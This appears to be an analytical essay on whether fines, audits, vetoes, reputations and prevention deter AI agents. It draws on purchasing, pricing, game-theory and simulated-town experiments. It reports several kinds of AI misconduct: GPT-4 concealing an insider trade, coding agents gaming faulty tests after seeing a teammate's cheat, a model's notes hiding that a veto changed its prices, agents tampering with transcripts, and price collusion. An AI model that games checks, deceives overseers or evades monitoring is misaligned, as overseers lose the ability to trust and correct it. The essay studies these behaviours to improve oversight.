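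Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also reduced the damage done by each punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, so it would take 16 of them instead of 6 to outweigh the gain from free-riding. Llama's average contribution stayed at about 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini's rose from 5.4 to 6.1. The wording of the rules apparently mattered more than the size of the sanction. When they rewrote the rules as a story about a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding dropped from 69% to 46%.

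This is weak evidence, since each variation ran only once and o1-mini's contributions varied widely. Penalties also had little to deter in Llama's case, because it contributed nearly everything anyway.

### Fines and audits in a purchasing task

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the most informative test of threatened fines. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges under an environmental regulation that required a certificate. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

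The instructions mentioned either no fine or one of three: a small fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, a medium fine of $4,800 with a "possible" audit, or a large fine of $7,200 with a "likely" audit. Okamoto and colleagues put the audit chances at roughly 20%, 50% and 80%, which makes the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. An assistant that only minimises expected cost should break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and comply under the large one.

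They also varied the wording of the rule. One version gave a command, another stated neutrally that the regulation existed, and a third described certified suppliers as optional. The table gives compliance rates for five of the models.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% | 100% |
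| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% | 18% |

Each rate comes from at most 25 attempts and could easily be off by ten percentage points, but many of the differences are much larger. Four of the five models complied far more often under the large fine with optional wording than under the small fine with neutral wording. Since the optional wording is more permissive, the increase must come from the larger fine.

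Language models also respond to a rule's wording when the penalty stays the same. Under the large fine, Gemini complied every time when the rule was worded as a command and 18% of the time when it was worded as optional, although the certified supplier was cheaper in both cases once the expected fine was included.

Under neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment at day-care centres, where Gneezy and Rustichini found that parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. A simpler explanation may be that the models expected serious consequences for breaking a regulation with no stated penalty. Telling them that the fine was small and an audit unlikely would then reduce the penalty they expected, and deterrence theory predicts that compliance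 would drop.

Weighing fines against savings can't explain all of the models' choices. When the instructions added that the board wanted to minimise costs, Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma almost never complied, whatever the fine. Yet with the large fine, the uncertified supplier was likely to cost the company more. These models seem to have responded to the word "cost" without working out which option would cost less. An urgent deadline had a similarly strong effect, reducing compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models under neutral wording and the small fine.

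The experiment separates the effect of wording from that of penalties, but not the effect of a penalty's probability from that of its size, because the two rise together. Earlier, in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn varied the stated risk of being caught when they tested a single model, GPT-4, in a simulated insider-trading task. Acting as a trader under pressure from its manager, GPT-4 traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason for the trade. According to Okamoto and colleagues' summary of the results, strong prohibitions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. Concealment was much less common in the purchasing task, where in 96% of violations the assistant mentioned the regulation it was breaking.

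### Simulating people who fear punishment

Other researchers ask a model what a person would do under threat of punishment. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 fictional people with realistic ages, incomes, religions and drug habits. For each person, a model chose one of three actions, one of them illegal, in a tempting situation. For example, a person who craved luxury could borrow money for a Hermès bag, steal the bag or walk away.

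The prompt described the likely punishment at one of six levels, from none to more than seven years in prison. In a country with statistics like those of a rich nation, 1.2% of the people simulated by Qwen2.5-72B stole the bag when the prompt didn't mention punishment. Crime rose sharply when the prompt ruled out legal consequences, and fell as the punishment became harsher. At level 3 (one to two years in prison for theft) and above, nobody committed any of the three crimes tested.

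The model clearly responds to the stated severity. The sharp rise at level zero also shows that it doesn't assume there will be no punishment when punishment isn't mentioned, which supports the simpler explanation of the small-fine effect.

But the model was predicting the choices of a fictional person, and it portrayed criminals crudely. In the simulation without stated punishments, every thief in that country was a drug user. The absence of theft at level 3 is also unrealistic, since people steal even where theft can lead to prison. The experiment therefore shows that the model has learned that punishment deters people, but it doesn't show that a threat would deter the model from breaking a rule in its own work.

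Wang and colleagues also simulated a company and three workers over four months. When new laws penalised one way of exploiting the workers, the model playing the company responded by looking for another that the law did not yet cover. The firms in Jin and colleagues' model behave similarly, redesigning a harmful practice after each sanction.

### Penalties and vetoes for price-fixing

Price-setting programs can learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable and so keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simple learning programs that raise prices this way. The researchers subtracted a penalty from a program's learning signal whenever its price exceeded the market average. Larger penalties reduced collusion more,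 and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it.

That is a textbook response to the size of a sanction, but it came from a penalty in training rather than a threat. The simulated regulator also saw every price and always imposed the penalty.

Language models that set prices react less uniformly to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez put pairs of models in a repeated pricing game and compared three kinds of oversight: recording what the models did, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing prices that were too high. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. The request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above it under all three kinds of oversight.

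The models' private notes suggest why. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just under, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to go beyond. Claude's notes described the lower price as its own discovery about the market, so an auditor reading them might not learn that the veto had caused the change. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes.

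None of the three interventions is a fine, so the study doesn't measure how sensitive models are to sanctions. Even the veto, which prevents violations instead of punishing them, didn't get every model to price competitively, because a model can comply with the cap and still charge too much.

Idowu and colleagues also list sanctions that limit what an agent can do next, even if losing money or points doesn't affect its behavior. A platform can cut off the agent's communication with other sellers, remove its access to shared memory or restrict which buyers it may deal with. The platform still has to work out which agent is responsible, and this is difficult when high prices result from several agents adapting to one another.

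### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues tested which institutions make selfish models cooperate. They ran six models through four dilemmas, collected more than 50,000 decisions, and rescaled the results so that 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Institution | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners also visible | 0.23 |
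| Reputation, with only a partner's own record visible | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

A contract here is an agreement to make payments that depend on what each player does, so it is close to a fine. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players earn 2 each and two defecting players earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. If both agree that a defector pays the other player 2, defecting always earns 1 and cooperating always earns 2. In the deterrence condition, g = 1, s = 2 and p = 1.

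The models had to write the contracts themselves and vote on which to use, and they did this well. But the game detects every defection and collects every payment, so the experiment shows how models behave when they cannot hide a defection.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates their decision to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who refuses to delegate can't exploit one who does. This gives the players a reason to cooperate without a penalty for violations.

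Reputation was the least effective institution because the models used it badly. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. If a good record benefits an agent so little, the threat of losing it is a weak sanction. Showing the models more of their partners' history made matters worse.

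Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Cooperation rose to 99% or more under contracts, mediation and repeated play, and fell to 2% without any institution. This suggests that competition between selfish agents can strengthen cooperation when the rules reward it.

### Learning from another agent's punishment

In Becker's city, one driver's ticket is meant to discourage others. In the purchasing task, news of a penalty greatly increased compliance in some models. When the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%, although the stated fine and audit hadn't changed. The models may have concluded that audits were more common than the instructions suggested, or taken the news as a sign of how companies are supposed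 to behave.

Experiments with programming teams gave less reassuring results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

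Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge each submission. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and every decision went into the record. Of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. The reviewer had not yet judged their own work, so they failed to learn from a teammate's sanction. The result doesn't show that agents keep cheating after being sanctioned themselves.

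In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and that the teammate had received a penalty. The result doesn't show whether the penalty or the loss of approval caused the drop. Agents who learned of the penalty still cheated far more often than agents who had never seen the cheat.

One reason is that they also learned from the record how to cheat, just as the fish vendors learned from repeated inspections how to hide hake. Another is that in most of the experiments an automatic check labelled work as accepted only if it passed the faulty test. Honest solutions failed that test, so a rejected cheat was no worse than honest work. The OpenAI agents with impossible tasks faced the same payoffs.

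The results also depend on the model. The agents in the reviewer and audit experiments all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### What a stated penalty means to a model

When a language model loses tokens in a game, it loses nothing it could have used later, unlike a person who pays a $200 fine. For the model, the penalty is a sentence in its instructions, and its effect depends on what else the model is instructed to do.

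In *CoopEval*, a deduction matters because the researchers told each model to maximise its points. In the purchasing task, the company would pay the fine, so an assistant that avoids it is saving its employer money. The model doesn't have to care about the penalty itself in either case. A fine on an agent's owner may therefore deter an agent instructed to save the owner money, while a threat to delete the agent or lower its score may have no effect. Most of these experiments test penalties on someone the model is serving or on a character it is playing.

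Numbers in the instructions can still change behaviour by degrees. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gave each model in its pricing experiments a discount factor, which sets how much future profits count compared with present ones. Prices rose steadily with this number, and models with a low discount factor competed instead of keeping prices high. But *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that innocuous-looking phrases can also raise or lower the prices models set, so a designer who announces a fine can't assume that the model responds only to the amount.

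A modified purchasing task could separate these influences. The researchers would keep the fine at $7,200 and raise only the stated chance of an audit, from 10% to 60%. The expected fine would rise from $720 to $4,320, above the $2,400 saving, so a model that minimises expected cost should switch to a certified supplier. They could then compare a 60% chance of a $7,200 fine with a 6% chance of a $72,000 fine, which have the same expected value. Finally, they could repeat both comparisons with the rule reworded.

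A test that only threatens a sanction can't show whether imposing it would change an agent's later behaviour. To find out, researchers have to impose the sanction and observe what the agent does afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) did this in a simulated town and found that repeated punishment did not change the main offender's behaviour.

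## A simulated town where punishment did not stop the main offender

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town called CoordX World to compare punishing crimes with making them impossible. The same Grok language model runs all ten residents. They modelled the town on Emergence World, a simulation in which the company Emergence AI let towns run on different models without enforcing any rules. Emergence World's Grok town turned violent and lost all ten residents within four days, so they chose Grok as the hardest case.

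### Crime and punishment in the town

Each resident takes one turn per game hour and picks from 39 tools, such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Residents work to earn credits, which they need to recharge their energy. Their pay depends on a score called Influence. After the first study, the researchers gave residents a reason to offend by adding 80 points to this score for each punch or act of intimidation. An offender loses 210 points when a report against them is proven.

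The researchers compared four ways of dealing with crime, and each resident's prompt described the one in force:

- With no enforcement, nothing happens to offenders.
- With witness reports, a victim or witness can report a crime, and the simulation decides at random whether the report counts as proven. The odds come from police statistics for the Australian state of New South Wales, and are 48.6% for intimidation.
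- With a signed record, residents digitally sign every action, which lets anyone check later who did it. A report succeeds whenever the signed entry exists.
- With refusal, the software rejects any attempt to use the four crime tools.

The project had 79 main runs across four studies. In the first study, signing alone made no clear difference. Towns with signatures but no enforcement averaged 9 crimes and towns without signatures averaged 12, with single runs ranging from 0 to 33.

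The second study ran each system five times, for three game days each. One resident, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and a reference to "physical confrontations".

| Second study | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness reports | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
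| Signed record | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There were about 70 more crimes across five runs with sanctions than without, but this could easily be chance, because single runs with the signed record had anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes. Sanctions were also very rare, because residents had to walk to the police station to report anything. With witness reports, 6% of crimes led to a sanction, and with the signed record, 4% did. Each sanction took away 210 points, so the expected penalty for a crime was about 13 points with witness reports and 9 with the signed record, while the offender gained 80.

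In the third study, residents could therefore report from anywhere. These runs lasted two game days, again with five runs for each system.

| Third study | Witness reports | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| By Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| By the other nine | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |

The difference between 42% and 92% mostly reflects how the researchers set up the simulation. They fixed the odds for witness reports in advance and always counted a signed entry as proof. The three reports that failed with the signed record matched no crime. The setup did not determine how residents would respond. There were fewer crimes with the signed record in four of the five pairs of runs. If each pair were a coin toss, this would happen in at least four pairs 19% of the time.

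### Was the main offender indifferent?

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a sanction had no observable effect on the resident who received it. In the third study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime one game hour later, on its next turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same resident, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

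An agent that weighed gains against penalties would also have kept offending, because the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. The offender's behavior therefore doesn't show that it was insensitive to sanctions. Residents reported about a third of crimes. By the researchers' rough estimate for intimidation, the expected penalty was 0.33 × 210 = 69 points with the signed record and about half that, 34 points, with witness reports. Both are below the 80 points that the crime gained.

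Anchor's own history supports a similar conclusion. It received a sanction for 54 of its 233 crimes (23%), so the penalty averaged about 49 points per crime. Returning to crime straight after a sanction isn't irrational at those odds. Becker's driver might also park illegally the day after getting a ticket, if he learned nothing new from it about how often inspectors come round.

We therefore can't tell from the sanctions whether Anchor was indifferent or calculating. Other evidence suggests it was indifferent, at least to points. In part of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence. An agent that offended to gain Influence should then have offended less, but crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. In its written reasoning, Anchor also treated being reported as more conflict, which it had been instructed in its profile to look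 for, so a sanction may even have been a small reward.

The results for the other nine residents are more encouraging for deterrence, since their crimes fell from 28 with witness reports to 11 with the signed record. They received only three sanctions between them, so most of them can't have learned from being punished. They may have reacted to the prompt, which said that a reported crime "may be proven" in the witness condition and "is always proven" with the signed record. The proof and what residents were told about it therefore changed together.

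This drop could also be explained by residents weighing the expected penalty against the gain. A resident that assumes half of all crimes get reported would expect a penalty of 51 points with witness reports, which is less than it gains, and 105 points with the signed record, which is more. But the prompt for the signed record also sounds stricter, and that could explain the drop too, since the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues showed that wording can strongly affect a model.

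### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary the size of the sanction and hold everything else fixed. The simulation could report one crime in three, chosen at random, so that the odds of a report wouldn't depend on whether residents chose to make one. Every report would lead to a sanction, and the prompt would state both the odds and the amount. Sanctions of 105, 210, 420 and 840 points would give expected penalties of 35, 70, 140 and 280 points per crime.

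An agent that weighs points should commit crimes at the two lower sanction levels and stop at the two higher ones. An agent that is insensitive to sanctions would offend about equally often at all four. If Anchor enjoys the conflict that a sanction brings, it might commit more crimes as the sanction increases.

The researchers could then repeat the test after changing one line of Anchor's profile so that it wants Influence instead of conflict. If the new Anchor stops at 420 points and the old one doesn't, the model can respond to penalties, but only when its instructions give it a reason to avoid them. That result would be more useful than "sanctions don't work on Grok" because it would tell a designer which agents to worry about.

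Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest separating proof from the announcement of proof by combining the signed record with the weaker statement that a crime may be proven, which would still be true. The reverse combination would require lying to the residents. The experiment would need far more than five runs per condition, because the runs varied so much. It would also need more than one offender and more than one model, because the evidence on repeated sanctions comes almost entirely from one character played by one version of Grok.

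### What reporting cost the reporters

Sanctions in the town depended on residents who were willing to report crimes, and offenders sometimes attacked those who did. In the second study, offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters in the runs with witness reports and 33 in the runs with the signed record, 25 of them in a single run. In the third study, the counts were 15 and 17.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these attacks as retribution. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the totals. Anchor attacked people constantly, and if it picked its victims evenly, each of the other nine residents would suffer about 11% of its crimes even without reporting anything. Crimes against reporters made up 12% of all crimes in the third study. To show retaliation, the researchers would have to compare how often Anchor attacked the same resident before and after a report.

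Even a modest fear of retaliation could matter here, because the reporting rate was close to the level at which crime no longer benefits the offender. With the signed record, that level is 80/210, or 38% of crimes, and residents reported 33%. With witness reports, the level is 78%, because half the reports of intimidation fail.

A signed record could also protect reporters by letting the system accept anonymous reports. The record provides the proof, so nobody has to trust the person who pointed to it. Anonymity would help a bystander more than a victim, since an offender who intimidated somebody when nobody else was around can guess who complained.

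The town's operator could have sanctioned every crime without relying on reports, because the signed record contained them all and a program could have searched it. The expected penalty would have risen to 210 points, well above the gain, so the study didn't test the strongest deterrence its technology allowed. However, such a search works only for violations that a program can recognise, and a program that can recognise a violation in advance can usually block it.

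### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, every town had an honest operator. The fourth study divided the residents among three organisations and let one organisation cheat. Organisation C had Anchor and three other residents, and organisations A and B had three residents each. In all 20 runs, the rules called for refusing the crime tools and sanctioning any crime that got through.

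In half the runs, C hosted the whole platform. It ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. No crimes took place when C was honest. When C cheated, it let its own residents commit crimes, deleted them from the log, and filed false reports against residents of A and B. Anchor committed 71 crimes in these five runs. Residents filed 42 complaints about them, and C upheld none. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and each one led to a sanction against an innocent resident.

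In the other half, each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record and checked every action itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the resident's own approved it. C tried the same cheats. Its software approved 79 attempted crimes by its own residents, but A and B refused every one, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

The researchers programmed the cheating, and the outcome follows from who was allowed to check what. The study therefore shows what a dishonest host can do, but doesn't measure how often real hosts would do it. The researchers couldn't know beforehand how the residents would react. The victims kept reporting and didn't retaliate, although the researchers had expected them to do one or the other: give up or strike back. Residents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although C had upheld none of them. Nobody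 proposed removing a resident of C, so the dishonest enforcer faced little risk from the agents it mistreated.

The study did not test one weakness of the unanimous approval rule, because C always checked the other organisations' actions correctly. A more aggressive cheat could refuse its competitors' lawful actions and halt their business. It could also protect an ally by denying that a real crime was in the record.

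Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in these results because they designed the protocol and the rules behind the signed record. They registered their plans before each study's main runs and published the data and code, which reduces this concern. A bigger limitation is that residents could use only the 39 tools and had no way to attack the record itself. The OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own transcripts in July would probably have looked for a way to attack it.

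### Making the crime impossible

In the first two studies, the software blocked all 124 attempted crimes across eight runs, 109 of them by Anchor. This worked regardless of what Anchor wanted or whether it cared about Influence. Prevention therefore has a major advantage over sanctions when an agent may be indifferent to them. But the design guaranteed this result, because the tools for committing crimes, such as the one for punching, had no effect.

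The first study included towns where the software allowed each type of crime up to a quota. In one run, residents used up the quota for intimidation and moved on to punching. A designer who blocks only the most common violation may just change which violation agents commit.

Listing every forbidden action was easy in the town because it had four crime tools, none with a lawful use. Most real tools have both lawful and harmful uses. An office agent, for example, can use the same email program to send an invoice or leak a customer list. The software can check who is sending a message and how many they have sent, but it can't reliably determine what the message will mean to its reader. Even in CoordX World, residents could still insult and mislead one another, or gang up on somebody, using tools that the rules allowed.

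Blocking also makes agents less useful, and the study didn't measure by how much. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from changing what an agent does. With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% without any defence. Under a stricter policy, they completed 67%.

Some evidence for prevention comes from a setting where it doesn't win by definition. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe Ng and Shen's simulated marketplace of 18 agents, in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. The mediator did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. But in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, where the game detected every defection, contracts with automatic payments did slightly better than mediators. Punishment seems to do worst when catching the violator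 takes effort or luck.

### Restricting or excluding the offender

An operator that can't list every forbidden action can still contain a known offender by limiting what it is able to do. Containment uses the same measures as some sanctions, such as exclusion, but it works even if the agent doesn't mind them.

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) recommends this approach for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know that it has been sanctioned. Johnson therefore wants the system to enforce every sanction by restricting access, which works even if the agent learns nothing. The design also tries to distinguish broken agents from hostile ones. However, the sanctions were never used in the simulations, so they remain untested.

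Containment could have cut crime in the town by around 70%. In the third study, Anchor committed about 23 crimes per run, and each had roughly a 23% chance of leading to a sanction. If Anchor had been removed from the town after its first sanction, it would have committed about four crimes per run. The other nine residents committed about four per run between them, so the total would have fallen from about 27 to about eight.

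Exclusion is also dangerous when it is misused. Organisation C's false reports took Influence from innocent residents, and if the sanction had been exclusion, those reports would have removed its competitors from the town. Someone also has to enforce exclusion, and the residents showed no interest in doing so.

An excluded agent may also come back under another name. Johnson's protocol limits the damage by giving newcomers very little voting weight and running extra checks on their contributions. But Anchor's behaviour came largely from its profile, and anyone with that profile can start another Anchor in seconds, so it makes more sense to sanction the operator.

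### Making the operator pay

A fine on the operator can work even if the agent doesn't care about anything, because the operator has money and can change the agent. In CoordX World, the operator could have prevented most of the crime by rewriting a few lines of Anchor's profile.

The law already treats employers in a similar way. Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if they broke company policy. Polinsky and Shavell reason that if a fine falls on an employee who can't pay it, the employee and employer together escape part of the penalty. This reasoning applies strongly to AI agents, which usually own nothing and so would escape the whole fine.

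Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider how such rules might apply to operators of language-model agents. Besides vicarious liability, an operator could be liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. The law isn't settled, and many scholars would instead treat a faulty agent as a defective product, which would shift much of the liability to its suppliers. Gabison and Xian also point out that anyone who wants to align an AI agent's incentives with their own has to understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do, which is a risky assumption, as Anchor shows.

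In theory, an operator that pays for all the harm its agents cause will monitor them as carefully as society would want. But Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that while monitoring discourages violations, it also produces evidence of those that still happen, and the company then pays for them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, mention a securities firm, Princeton Newport, whose own trading records and taped phone calls the government used against it.

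They illustrate the problem with a company whose employees commit five violations if it doesn't monitor them. The authorities detect each with a probability of 1/5. If the company monitors, there are only three violations, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of F for each detected violation, the company expects to pay

5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring, and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it.

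Monitoring prevents two violations but raises the company's expected fines by half, not counting the cost of monitoring. The larger the fine, the more the company saves by not monitoring, from 50 at F = 100 to 500 at F = 1,000.

But monitoring can also lower the expected fines. If it cut the violations to two and raised the probability of detection only to 1/3, the expected fines would drop to 0.67F, and a large enough fine would make monitoring worthwhile for the company. This happens when monitoring reduces violations by a larger factor than it raises the probability of detection. If an operator's agents ignore sanctions, monitoring that leads only to more sanctions deters nothing, so the operator has a strong reason not to monitor. To reduce violations, it has to use what it finds to restrict or change the agents.

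Arlen and Kraakman propose a reduced fine for companies that monitor properly and report what they find, and a high fine for the rest. Suppose each violation does 10 units of harm and monitoring costs 10. The reduced fine should be the harm divided by the probability of detection, or 20. A company that monitors then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 20 = 30 in fines, which equals the harm its employees still cause, plus 10 for the monitoring. Any fine above 40 for companies that don't monitor makes monitoring cheaper.

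The reduced fine shouldn't be zero, because a company that monitored correctly could then expand a harmful business as far as it liked. An AI operator, for example, might run a million poorly behaved agents under excellent supervision. Courts also have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and they have little guidance for AI agents. Arlen and Kraakman still think that even a badly specified duty to monitor is better than giving companies a reason not to look for violations.

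A shared record like the one in CoordX World is another solution, because the operator can't reduce the evidence by choosing not to monitor. Suppose other organisations hold the record and the probability of detection is 1/2 whatever the operator does. With F = 100, the operator pays an average of 250 for five violations and 150 for three, so monitoring that cuts violations from five to three is worthwhile if it costs less than 100.

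The record has to contain the right information. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that shows one agent calling an outside service but omits that another agent gave it the task. An investigator would blame the wrong agent, and possibly the wrong company. They also prove that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a tool requires a person's approval and the log doesn't record approvals, signatures can't establish whether anyone gave it.

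### Employees who report their employer

An operator may also ask the agent to commit the violation. People are more willing to request profitable misconduct from an AI agent than from a person, and the AI agent is more likely to comply. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* suggests that people are more willing to ask partly because delegating to a machine can reduce the moral discomfort of cheating, such as having to see oneself as dishonest.

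*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bystanders can limit the harm from delegating to AI. 600 people told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to favour profit over accuracy when reporting the roll of a die. Dishonest reports could cost a charity money. As expected, delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to a human.

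Another 300 people acted as observers, who could pay some of their own money to flag an instruction. Flagging cancelled the gain of the person who gave the instruction and benefited the charity instead. Observers were more likely to flag worse instructions, and it made no difference whether an instruction was addressed to a human or an AI. Since people gave worse instructions to AI agents, observers flagged instructions to AI more often. When Purcell and colleagues combined the flagging with how the agents behaved, it fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI.

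Real whistleblowers risk more than a small payment. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. They recommend that a whistleblower programme for AI offer financial rewards, protection and anonymous reporting, none of which the residents who reported Anchor had.

Whistleblowers can report an instruction before the agent acts on it, which neither a signed record nor a tool filter can do. Anchor's profile called for physical confrontations from the start, and an employee who read it could have reported it before the first punch. This works only if the instruction reveals the intention. If an operator tells an agent to maximise profit and deliberately avoids asking how, an employee has much less to report.
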